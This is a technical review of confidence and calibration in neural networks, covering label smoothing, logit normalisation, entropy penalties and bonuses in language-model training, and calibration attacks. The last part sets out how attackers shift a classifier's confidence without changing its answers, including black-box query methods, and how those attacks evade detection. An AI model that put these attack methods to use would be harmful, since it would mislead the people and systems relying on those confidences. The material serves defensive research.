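Xia and colleagues found evidence of the uneven push in test images. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so two images can have the same confidence but different largest logits. In the smoothed networks, the largest logit was higher for wrong answers than for right answers of the same confidence. With cross-entropy, it was roughly the same for both.

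*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found a milder effect when it compared model uncertainty with the spread of annotators' labels. The correlation was 0.49 with ordinary labels and between 0.45 and 0.49 across smoothing strengths. Smoothing gives every example a target with the same entropy, so it can't teach a network which examples are ambiguous. But this test concerned ambiguity, and a network can also be wrong about examples on which people agree.

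### Logit normalisation

The extra information in the largest logit makes a repair possible without retraining. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, replaced the usual confidence with

s(x) = maxₖ (zₖ − z̄) / (Σₖ |zₖ − z̄|^p)^(1/p)

where z̄ is the average logit. The network's answer stays the same. Only the score that decides whether to accept it changes. They chose p on held-out data to give the lowest AURC.

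In a study of 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, some were accurate but strangely bad at detecting their own errors. EfficientNet-V2-XL, for example, had a risk of at least 5% at every coverage. With logit normalisation, it reached a risk of 2% at 55% coverage. Across all the classifiers, the best simple repairs cut a normalised form of AURC by up to 62%, using no more than one labelled example per class. Afterwards, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it did at selective classification. The gains also remained when the data changed.

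Many of the classifiers with poor rankings, including the EfficientNet-V2 family, come from training recipes that use label smoothing. Xia and colleagues therefore suggest smoothing as one cause, but they didn't check every recipe, and the recipes also differ in other ways.

They also explain why the repair works. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives two images logits of zero for all but two classes. The other two logits are 10 and 8 for the first image, and 14 and 12.3 for the second, so both images have a confidence of about 0.85. With p at 5, their normalised scores are 0.94 and 0.92, so the second image ranks lower. This helps because, in a smoothed network, the image with the larger top logit is more likely to be misclassified.

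Xia and colleagues prove a version of this for positive logits that all rise by the same amount. The formula above subtracts the average logit, which would cancel such a rise, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. But in their networks the average was already close to zero, and the few largest logits mostly determined the score, as in this example.

For the smoothed transformer and segmentation network, normalisation brought the risk-coverage curves close to those of cross-entropy. It did little for the networks trained with cross-entropy, because their top logits carried almost no extra information about errors. Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping the ordinary confidence for models that don't benefit. Normalisation doesn't always work for smoothed networks either. In one street scene, a large misclassified area still ranked among the confident predictions afterwards. The normalised score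 is not a probability, so anyone who needs calibrated probabilities must obtain them separately.

### Does the confidence penalty do the same damage?

Neither Zhu's nor Xia's team tested the penalty of Pereyra and colleagues. That penalty should avoid the uneven push because its entropy term ignores the label. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) also notes this difference from label smoothing. The table shows the push on the largest logit when there are ten classes, the confidence is 0.90 and the remaining probability is split equally among the other classes. A positive number lowers the logit.

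| Method | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Smoothing lowers the logit only when the prediction is right, while the penalty treats both cases alike.

The confidence penalty may still make right answers harder to separate from wrong ones, because uneven pushes may not be the only cause of that damage. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, label smoothing pushes almost every example towards the same confidence, regardless of difficulty. A strong confidence penalty would do the same.

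In *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 34-layer ResNets with several losses and directly tested how well errors could be detected from confidence. "Errors accepted" is the share of wrong answers that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of right ones.

| Data | Measure, % | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Confidence penalty |
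|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 86.3 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Errors accepted | 45.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 | 45.4 |
| ImageNet | AUROC | 86.0 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet | Errors accepted | 46.9 | 52.1 | 48.5 | 47.0 |

The confidence penalty was almost indistinguishable from cross-entropy, and label smoothing was somewhat worse, as expected from the gradients. When Cui and colleagues ranked predictions by entropy instead of confidence, the penalty scored 0.8 to 0.9 AUROC points below cross-entropy. They don't give the variation between runs for these methods, so differences this small may not mean much.

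The penalty was also weak, with a weight of 0.1 on ImageNet. The ECE rose from 0.037 to 0.102 at a weight of 0.15 and to 0.333 at 0.30, while accuracy kept rising slightly. Cui and colleagues don't report error detection at those weights, so a strong penalty might still damage the ranking.

Their own method varies the penalty with the difficulty of each training image. They estimate difficulty by using CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images, to measure how typical an image's features are of its class. Harder images get a stronger penalty, which is roughly the opposite of how label smoothing distributes its penalty. This raised AUROC to 87.5% on CIFAR-100 and 86.5% on ImageNet. It also made the choice of penalty strength matter much less. On ImageNet, the ECE stayed between 0.016 and 0.019 at every penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.30.

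## What does penalising confidence do in language models?

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it picks the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens. Its confidence affects how far people can trust a single answer and how much its answers vary when it tries a problem many times. Limiting confidence can help with both. However, the original confidence penalty works poorly with such large vocabularies. In reasoning tasks, training a model to be more confident can also raise its accuracy.

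### How calibrated are language models?

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, usually leaves it well calibrated. Developers then fine-tune the model on example instructions and answers (instruction tuning), and after that on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other (preference alignment). This later training often makes the model overconfident. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Xiao, Hou and colleagues measured four open models after preference alignment and found ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201 on multiple-choice questions. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, answered 62% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.195.

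Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can also harm calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more a model's entropy collapsed during this training, the worse its calibration became.

Confidence here means token probability. If a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens, its confidence in A is A's share of the four letters' total, 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. A model can also write "I'm 90% sure", but this stated confidence need not match its token probabilities. The training losses discussed below act on token probabilities, so they may not change stated confidence.

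Calibration is also harder to measure for longer answers. The same answer can have many wordings, so the probability of one wording is weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

### Overconfidence after preference alignment

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of aligned language models to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, an aligned model should favour it about 70% of the time, but such models often favour it almost every time. A training pair usually records only which response won, much as an ordinary classifier's training example has a single label, and this pushes the model towards certainty. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option even when that option is wrong.

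They then ask when fine-tuning can restore calibration. They compare models with the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero. Models less accurate than this are in the calibratable regime, where they could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Models more accurate than this are in the non-calibratable regime, where ECE must be above zero by definition.

This threshold can't limit every kind of recalibration. The best possible recalibration removes all calibration error, and it can't lower accuracy because it predicts the most frequent class among the inputs that share an output. The non-calibratable regime can therefore describe only what a network achieves through its own weights, without later correction.

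For the calibratable regime, Xiao and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which is plain cross-entropy training on the letter of the correct answer, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Cross-entropy is very high on confident errors, so CFT greatly reduces confidence in wrong answers and slightly raises it in right ones.

The regularised version (RCFT) also trains on the text of the questions, which raises accuracy enough to move the models into the non-calibratable regime. RCFT therefore adds a term for calibration error. During training, it repeatedly sorts the questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin and pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy, much like histogram binning. A model trained with the calibration term alone reached an ECE near zero by guessing at random, with an accuracy of 25%.

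The table gives the ECE on 2,000 other questions from the same three datasets.

| Model | After alignment | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

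CFT had the lowest ECE on all four models and raised accuracy by one to four points. But temperature scaling had a lower class-wise ECE than CFT on all four, a measure that covers the probabilities of every option. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data, each method had the lower ordinary ECE on two models, but CFT led by much larger margins.

RCFT raised Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu's accuracy from 62% to 83%, but only from 78% to 80% on ARC-Challenge, so most of the gain seems specific to the training datasets.

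### Label smoothing during instruction tuning

Label smoothing did little for three of these four models. It worked much better one stage earlier. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* applied a smoothing share of 0.1 while tuning pretrained models on three instruction datasets. These are the ECEs on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, without and with smoothing:

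| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by about one point at most. These results differ from Xiao and colleagues', possibly because smoothing here limited overconfidence as it developed, whereas in their work it had to reverse existing overconfidence.

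Smoothing helped less in smaller models of the Llama 3 family, with 3 billion and especially 1 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that a small model with a large vocabulary can't become very confident in the first place. The last layer computes the logits from D hidden values, and their overall size can't exceed ρ√D, where ρ depends on the sizes of the weights and hidden values. With a vocabulary of V tokens, this limits confidence to about

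1 / (1 + V e^(−ρ√D))

For a vocabulary of 128,000 and a ρ of 0.3, the limit is 0.86 when D is 2,048 and 0.9994 when D is 4,096. Smoothing can only make an already underconfident model more underconfident.

Gemma-2-2B doesn't fit this theory well. It has a small hidden layer and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and gained the most from smoothing. The paper attributes this to a cap that Gemma 2 places on its logits. But a cap makes large logits smaller, which by the same formula should limit confidence further. The value of ρ can also differ between models, so size and vocabulary alone don't determine whether smoothing will help.

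Label smoothing is also harder to run efficiently, because it needs the logits of the whole vocabulary, which fast implementations of cross-entropy avoid storing. For 8,192 tokens with Gemma-2-2B, the standard computation took 28 GB of memory. The paper's implementation reduced this to 1.2 GB and was faster.

### When a model can try many times

On some problems, a model can make many attempts and a program can check them. A compiler with tests can check code, and a proof assistant can check proofs. The relevant measure is then pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

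*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two problems. One model always solves the first but is so confident in a wrong answer to the second that more attempts don't help, and its score stays at 50%. Another model has a 0.1 probability of solving each problem on each attempt, so it scores 10% with one attempt, 52% with seven and 81% with 16.

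Llama-3-8B was trained on competition mathematics to give answers without reasoning. Between the first and fourth passes through the data, the share of problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 65% to 45%. Some of the successes in 256 attempts must be lucky guesses, since many answers are small whole numbers.

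Their remedy, direct coverage optimisation (DCO), trains on pass@N itself:

L = −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N)

where p is the probability of the whole correct answer. Compared with cross-entropy, this multiplies the gradient by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

When N is 256, F falls from 0.88 at p = 0.001 to 0.21 at p = 0.01 and 0.00003 at p = 0.05. The model learns almost nothing more from an example once p is well above 1/N. Like focal loss, DCO removes the training signal that increases confidence, but never trains the model to lower the probability of a correct answer.

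When the model writes out its reasoning, p is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that lead to the answer, so Chen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. After five passes with N = 64, DCO lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8% but raised pass@64 from 60.9% to 64.3%.

Theorem proving is a more realistic test because a proof assistant checks every step. Applying DCO to each proof step gave only small gains with a single model. But models trained with different values of N search differently, some trying few options at each step and others many. Five of them together proved 43.6% of the theorems in the MiniF2F benchmark, compared with 39.5% for a cross-entropy model with the same total number of attempts.

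### The confidence penalty with 128,000 classes

The 2017 penalty worked well for next-word prediction on Penn Treebank, with a vocabulary of 10,000. Li, Chen and colleagues tried it when fine-tuning a Llama 3 model with a vocabulary of 128,000 in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). With the best penalty weight they found, 0.1, a sample of the model's writing about Atlantis contained stray fragments of foreign words and computer code.

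Li and colleagues explain this by the derivative of the entropy with respect to a token's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But training changes logits, and the gradient on any one improbable token's logit is tiny. The number of such tokens seems a better explanation. With 128,000 classes and β at 0.1, the earlier balance condition, p ln(p/q) = 1/β, gives the lowest loss on a known token at a confidence of 0.77. The other 23% is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, nearly all of it nonsense in that context. With β at 0.05, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.9997. The range of β that is neither too weak nor too strong is therefore very narrow.

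Fine-tuning probably stops long before the model reaches that minimum, but even a small chance of nonsense at each token adds up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one.

Label smoothing should have the same problem, since a smoothing parameter of 0.1 spreads a tenth of the target probability across the whole vocabulary. Multiple-choice tests wouldn't reveal it, because they compare the probabilities of only a few answer letters. The common practice of excluding improbable tokens when generating text would hide much of it.

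Li and colleagues propose a different loss, called GEM:

L = Σₖ qₖ (ln pₖ − ln p_y)

where p is the model's output and q is the same output at a temperature τ below 1, which makes it more concentrated. Treating q as fixed at each step, the gradient on logit i is qᵢ − yᵢ instead of cross-entropy's pᵢ − yᵢ. For the earlier output of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, with the first class correct and τ at 0.7, GEM raises the correct logit with a force of 0.035, about a third of cross-entropy's. It lowers the other two with forces of 0.030 and 0.004, and the last of these is only about a fifth of cross-entropy's, so GEM spares the least probable class the most.

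If 90% of the training texts continue with one token and 10% with another, GEM's best output gives them probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. A token that never occurs at that point gets zero probability, so GEM flattens the distribution only among plausible tokens.

Tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 61,000 conversations gave an entropy of 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On a set of programming problems, the two models did about equally well with one attempt (32.6% and 32.7%), but with 100 attempts GEM solved 82.5% and cross-entropy 75.5%. GEM also reduced forgetting. Its average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points during tuning, compared with 1.5 for cross-entropy.

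All the programming samples used a temperature of 0.6. A higher temperature would also make the cross-entropy model's answers more varied, and the comparison doesn't show how much of GEM's advantage would remain.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists new loss functions as one remedy for lost diversity, alongside noise in the inputs, different sampling methods and combinations of models. It attributes part of the problem to small, curated datasets, which lead a model to overfit the most common patterns and neglect rarer ones.

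### The entropy bonus in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model then tends to settle on a few approaches and stop exploring others. The entropy bonus of the 1990s was meant to prevent this.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (a different team from the one that varied the penalty by image difficulty), trained 11 models on mathematics and code without a bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

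R = b − a e^H

where a and b depend on the model and the data. The model gains accuracy by using up entropy, and when none is left, accuracy stops at b − a. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about one point. Cui and colleagues caution that the law may not be universal, since other groups saw different patterns with other models and data.

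Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces tokens that were already probable. For one step of size η, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), π(a) A(a))

where π(a) is the probability of token a, and A(a), its advantage, measures how much better than average the result was. Rewarding a probable token lowers the entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. In a capable model the probable tokens are usually the better ones, so the covariance stays positive and the entropy keeps falling.

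The plain entropy bonus did not solve this. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and at 0.01 the entropy exploded. A weight of 0.005 kept the entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with the other settings.

A more selective method worked. In the first step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.7, compared with 0.003 over all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore restricted changes for only the tokens with the highest covariance, at most 0.2% of the total. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

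The method in *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) is also selective. It strengthens the reward at uncertain tokens, up to a limit, without directly pushing the output towards a uniform distribution. The paper found that entropy is high at tokens that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however". Common algorithms can also affect entropy when they clip large changes in a token's probability as a routine safeguard. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it.

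### Why rewarding confidence can also help

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the reverse of a confidence penalty, lowering a model's entropy without using any correct answers. In one version, the model is trained with a single reward for each solution, the negative sum of the entropies at each token. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with 60,000 labelled examples on most mathematics and coding tasks. Another version keeps the weights fixed and sharpens the model's output probabilities as it writes.

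This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on one problem, where it is the most likely answer, and 0.3 on another, where a wrong answer has 0.4. A single attempt succeeds 35% of the time on average. If training moves all the probability to the most likely answer on each problem, this rises to 50%. But with 16 attempts, the average chance that at least one is right falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy for a single attempt puts all the probability on the most likely answer, and that the optimal confidence falls as the number of attempts grows.

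Lowering entropy therefore helps when a model gets one attempt and its most likely answers tend to be right. Agarwal and colleagues say their method depends on this link between confidence and correctness. The method helped less with Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at mathematics, and did not help on questions about individual people's values.

Cui and colleagues' curve fits this too, since accuracy rises as entropy falls. They consider it safe to lower entropy early in training, when confidence is still a good guide to correctness, and cite Agarwal and colleagues. They object to lowering it over long training, when the model has to find new solutions with little entropy left.

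Some of the gains may not depend on whether training raises or lowers entropy. Tianle Wang's blog post *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an experiment in which raising entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved a small Qwen model's mathematics score by 27.4%. Agarwal and colleagues note that raising entropy alone eventually makes a model collapse. But briefly raising or lowering it might, for example, teach the model to present its answers in the expected format. Many of the striking results come from Qwen models. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, lowering the entropy over the meanings of answers, instead of their wordings, raised a Qwen model's mathematics score from 33.7% to 51.6% without any labels.

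These models may have seen the test questions in pre-training, in which case greater confidence might only have brought out memorised answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (ICML 2026) addressed this by pre-training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data cleared of such questions. About ten steps of entropy minimisation on a single unlabelled problem still improved the model's mathematics, logic and coding. That little training can hardly have taught the model much, so the gain probably came from better use of what it had already learned.

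## Can an attacker change a network's confidence without changing its answer?

An attacker can raise or lower a network's confidence without changing its answer by altering an image too slightly to notice. Temperature scaling fitted to ordinary data gives almost no protection. Other defences reduce the damage, and one approach can put a mathematical limit on it, but mostly for very small changes.

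### From wrong answers to wrong confidence

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that a network errs. With an image x, an attacker might change no pixel value by more than a small amount ε. The fast gradient sign method calculates how the loss depends on each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

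An image has thousands of pixel values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the logits.

A calibration attack uses the same kind of search to change the network's confidence, but discards any alteration that changes the predicted class. In the hospital example, lowering the software's confidence in right answers would overload the radiologist with easy scans, and raising its confidence in wrong answers would let those errors pass without review. Staff who monitored only accuracy would not notice either attack.

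*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a lender that grants loans only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay. An attacker could try to bankrupt the lender by raising the model's confidence in applicants who will default. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) adds that some attackers may want the damage to calibration to be noticed. A lender that monitors calibration might take its model out of service when calibration suddenly gets worse.

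### Four forms of attack

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four forms:

- An underconfidence attack narrows the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up.
- An overconfidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class towards 1.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones.
- A random confidence attack picks a random target for each input and moves the confidence towards it.

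Only maximum miscalibration requires the attacker to know the true labels.

Obadinma and colleagues ran both white-box attacks, where the attacker has the network's weights and can follow the gradient, and black-box attacks, where the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Their black-box attack repeatedly changes a random square patch of the image, and keeps the change if the confidence moves in the direction the attacker wants and the answer stays the same. It could change each pixel value by up to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and try up to 1,000 times.

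They attacked a 50-layer ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100, on Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and on German traffic signs, using 500 test images from each. These are the ECEs for the black-box attacks:

| Network | Data | Accuracy, % | No attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 88.1 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
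| ResNet | Caltech-101 | 96.6 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet | Traffic signs | 97.2 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT | CIFAR-100 | 93.5 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| ViT | Caltech-101 | 96.1 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT | Traffic signs | 94.7 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

Three of the attacks raised the ECE to between 0.34 and 0.62. The overconfidence attack had a much smaller effect, because accurate networks have little room for overconfidence. It lowered the ECE in four of the six cases, all of them networks that were underconfident before the attack. It can still do harm, because it also raises confidence in wrong answers.

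Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. On CIFAR-100, cutting the ViT's confidence from about 90% to below 80% took 20 queries on average, while trying to raise it by ten points took 884. The softmax explains part of this. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 requires narrowing the gap between the logits by 0.8, while raising it to 0.99 requires widening the gap by 2.4.

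Larger networks usually took more queries to attack but ended up about as badly calibrated as smaller ones. Attacks designed for one network also worked on another, though less well. Images altered by the white-box underconfidence attack on the ViT raised the ResNet's ECE from 0.051 to 0.196.

Calibration attacks can be hard to detect. On CIFAR-100, a frequency-based detector perfectly separated ordinary black-box adversarial examples from clean images, but its AUROC fell to 71% for the underconfidence attack and to 52%, close to chance, for the overconfidence attack. The same detector's AUROC was at least 95% for white-box attacks on traffic signs.

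### How ECE rises while accuracy stays the same

In the earlier example, the network made 1,000 predictions, 600 with a confidence of 0.95 and 400 with 0.70. It got 780 right and 220 wrong. Suppose an attacker lowers the confidence of every right answer to 0.55 and raises that of every wrong answer to 0.99.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Average confidence | 0.85 | 0.65 |
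| ECE | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Answers above a threshold of 0.8 | 600 | 220 |
| Errors among them | 60 | 220 |

The new ECE is 0.78 × 0.45 + 0.22 × 0.99 = 0.57. A system that accepts only confident answers would now accept all of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones.

The theoretical maximum follows from the same arithmetic. With K classes, the confidence in a right answer can't fall below 1/K, so a network with accuracy q has an ECE of at most

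q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K

For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, this is 0.99, but the attack reached only 0.61. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of queries. The stopping rule probably matters too, because the attack on a right answer stops once the top two classes are nearly tied, which can happen at a confidence close to 0.5. If every right answer ended at 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, the ECE would be 0.56.

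### Rejecting errors under attack

Galil and El-Yaniv had already shown in 2021 how such attacks affect selective classification. Their method moves the input one step along the sign of the confidence's gradient, lowering confidence if the answer is right and raising it if the answer is wrong. If the step changes the answer, the method halves the step and tries again.

In the black-box attacks on ImageNet networks, the attacker calculated the gradient on ten ResNets of its own and queried the target network only for its answers. The table gives the AURC (lower is better) for three maximum step sizes. Ranking the predictions at random would give an AURC equal to the error rate.

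| Network | Random ranking | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 0.240 | 0.070 | 0.142 | 0.437 | 0.457 |
| Five such ResNets, averaged | 0.224 | 0.064 | 0.083 | 0.279 | 0.381 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.223 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.282 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.237 | 0.318 |

Accuracy didn't change in any of these tests. At the largest step size, all four rankings were worse than random, so predictions made with higher confidence tended to be wrong more often. The single ResNet was affected most, probably because the attacker's own networks had the same design. Averaging five networks reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

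The smallest step is about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so saving the image would mostly remove it. The middle step is just over one level and would be practical. In a white-box attack of that size on EfficientNet-B0, nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

They also attacked SelectiveNet, a design that learns when to decline an input. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, accepted 77.8% of the test images and got 0.67% of those wrong. The white-box attack raised that error rate to 8.29%. The network's error rate on all test images was 6.46%, so accepting every error would have produced a rate of 8.3%. The attack therefore moved practically every error into the accepted group.

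An attacker who doesn't know the true labels could use another accurate model to guess which answers are right. Someone attacking the lender wouldn't need the other model, because raising confidence in every approval would be enough.

### Does recalibration survive an attack?

Obadinma and colleagues tested many defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives the ResNet's ECE before and after the black-box attack.

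| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 → 0.606 | 0.035 → 0.397 | 0.019 → 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 → 0.643 | 0.014 → 0.347 | 0.019 → 0.396 |
| Spline calibration | 0.020 → 0.681 | 0.019 → 0.104 | 0.018 → 0.129 |
| Adversarial training | 0.035 → 0.431 | 0.038 → 0.079 | 0.017 → 0.160 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.048 → 0.504 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 0.020 → 0.324 |
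| Misleading outputs (AAA) | 0.038 → 0.225 | 0.061 → 0.100 | 0.023 → 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 → 0.218 | 0.026 → 0.065 | 0.019 → 0.097 |

A temperature fitted to clean images left the attacked network about as badly calibrated as no correction. One temperature can't reverse an attack that raises some confidences and lowers others. A variant that learned from both clean and attacked images, and chose a temperature for each input, still had ECEs of 0.617, 0.319 and 0.468 after the attack. Spline calibration, which fits a flexible curve to the confidences, worked much better on two datasets but failed on CIFAR-100.

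Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, helped on all three datasets but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88% to 79%. Obadinma and colleagues proposed training on calibration attacks instead, which preserved more accuracy but gave less protection. They also tested three networks from a public ranking of robust models. These networks had ECEs of 0.21 to 0.25 after the attack, but their ECEs were already 0.14 to 0.19 before it, and their accuracy was only 62–69%.

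AAA alters the network's outputs to mislead attackers who search by querying it. Its success may therefore come from gradient masking, and might not carry over to an attacker who has the weights.

Compression scaling, also proposed by Obadinma and colleagues, performed best overall. It assumes that an accurate network rarely gives low confidences unless someone has attacked it, so it maps low confidences into a narrow, higher range. This can lower the ECE without making errors easier to find. In the worked example, raising 0.55 to 0.90 and leaving 0.99 unchanged would cut the ECE from 0.57 to 0.30. But every wrong answer would still have a higher confidence than every right one, and the system with a threshold of 0.8 would now accept all 1,000 answers.

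Adversarial training looks better in Emde and colleagues' tests on ImageNet. Their strongest attack lowered the probability of the true class without changing the network's answer, and altered each pixel value by at most 2/255. It raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of an ordinary 50-layer ResNet from 0.037 to 0.472. An adversarially trained ResNet had a higher ECE before the attack, 0.090, but no attack of that size raised its ECE above 0.135.

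Galil and El-Yaniv had found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack. The results may not conflict, because Emde and colleagues measured ECE while Galil and El-Yaniv focused mainly on ranking. If an attacker can change a network's confidence only a little, the network may keep a low ECE and still give some wrong answers more confidence than correct ones.

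### Certified calibration

A defence that survives today's attacks may fail against a better one. Certification instead proves a limit on an attack's effect that holds for every change to the input up to a given size. Emde and colleagues apply this to calibration using Gaussian smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the network's outputs. A small change to the input can change the combined output only a little.

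For each input, smoothing gives a radius R. If a change to the input has a length of at most R, smoothing guarantees that the answer stays the same and the confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Length here is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. The guarantees are statistical because they depend on a finite number of noisy copies of the input, and they apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

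The worst Brier score then follows directly. Emde and colleagues use a version that compares only the top confidence with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is highest when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer its highest:

worst Brier score = (1/N) [Σ_right (1 − lₙ)² + Σ_wrong uₙ²]

Suppose an attack can lower the confidence of a right answer from 0.90 to as low as 0.80, and raise the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.60 to as high as 0.75. The score is (0.01 + 0.36)/2 = 0.185 before the attack and at most (0.04 + 0.5625)/2 = 0.30 after it.

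The worst ECE is harder to find because opposite gaps cancel within a bin, so pushing every confidence to its most harmful limit may not give the highest ECE. Emde and colleagues search jointly for the confidence and bin of each prediction that maximise the ECE. Their solver found ECE values up to 0.2 higher than two simpler methods did. But the search is approximate and can stop below the maximum, so its result is only an estimate of the worst case. The bound on the Brier score is exact, given the limits on each confidence.

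The amount of noise determines what size of change a certificate can usefully cover. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.25, the worst-case Brier score was about twice the ordinary score for lightly smoothed networks, and less than 50% above it for heavily smoothed ones. But heavy smoothing gave worse scores at small radii. A radius of 0.25 is small for a photograph, because spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it is about a sixth of a brightness level per value. Changing every value by 2/255, as in the attack on the ResNet, produces a change of length about 3, which was the largest radius tested.

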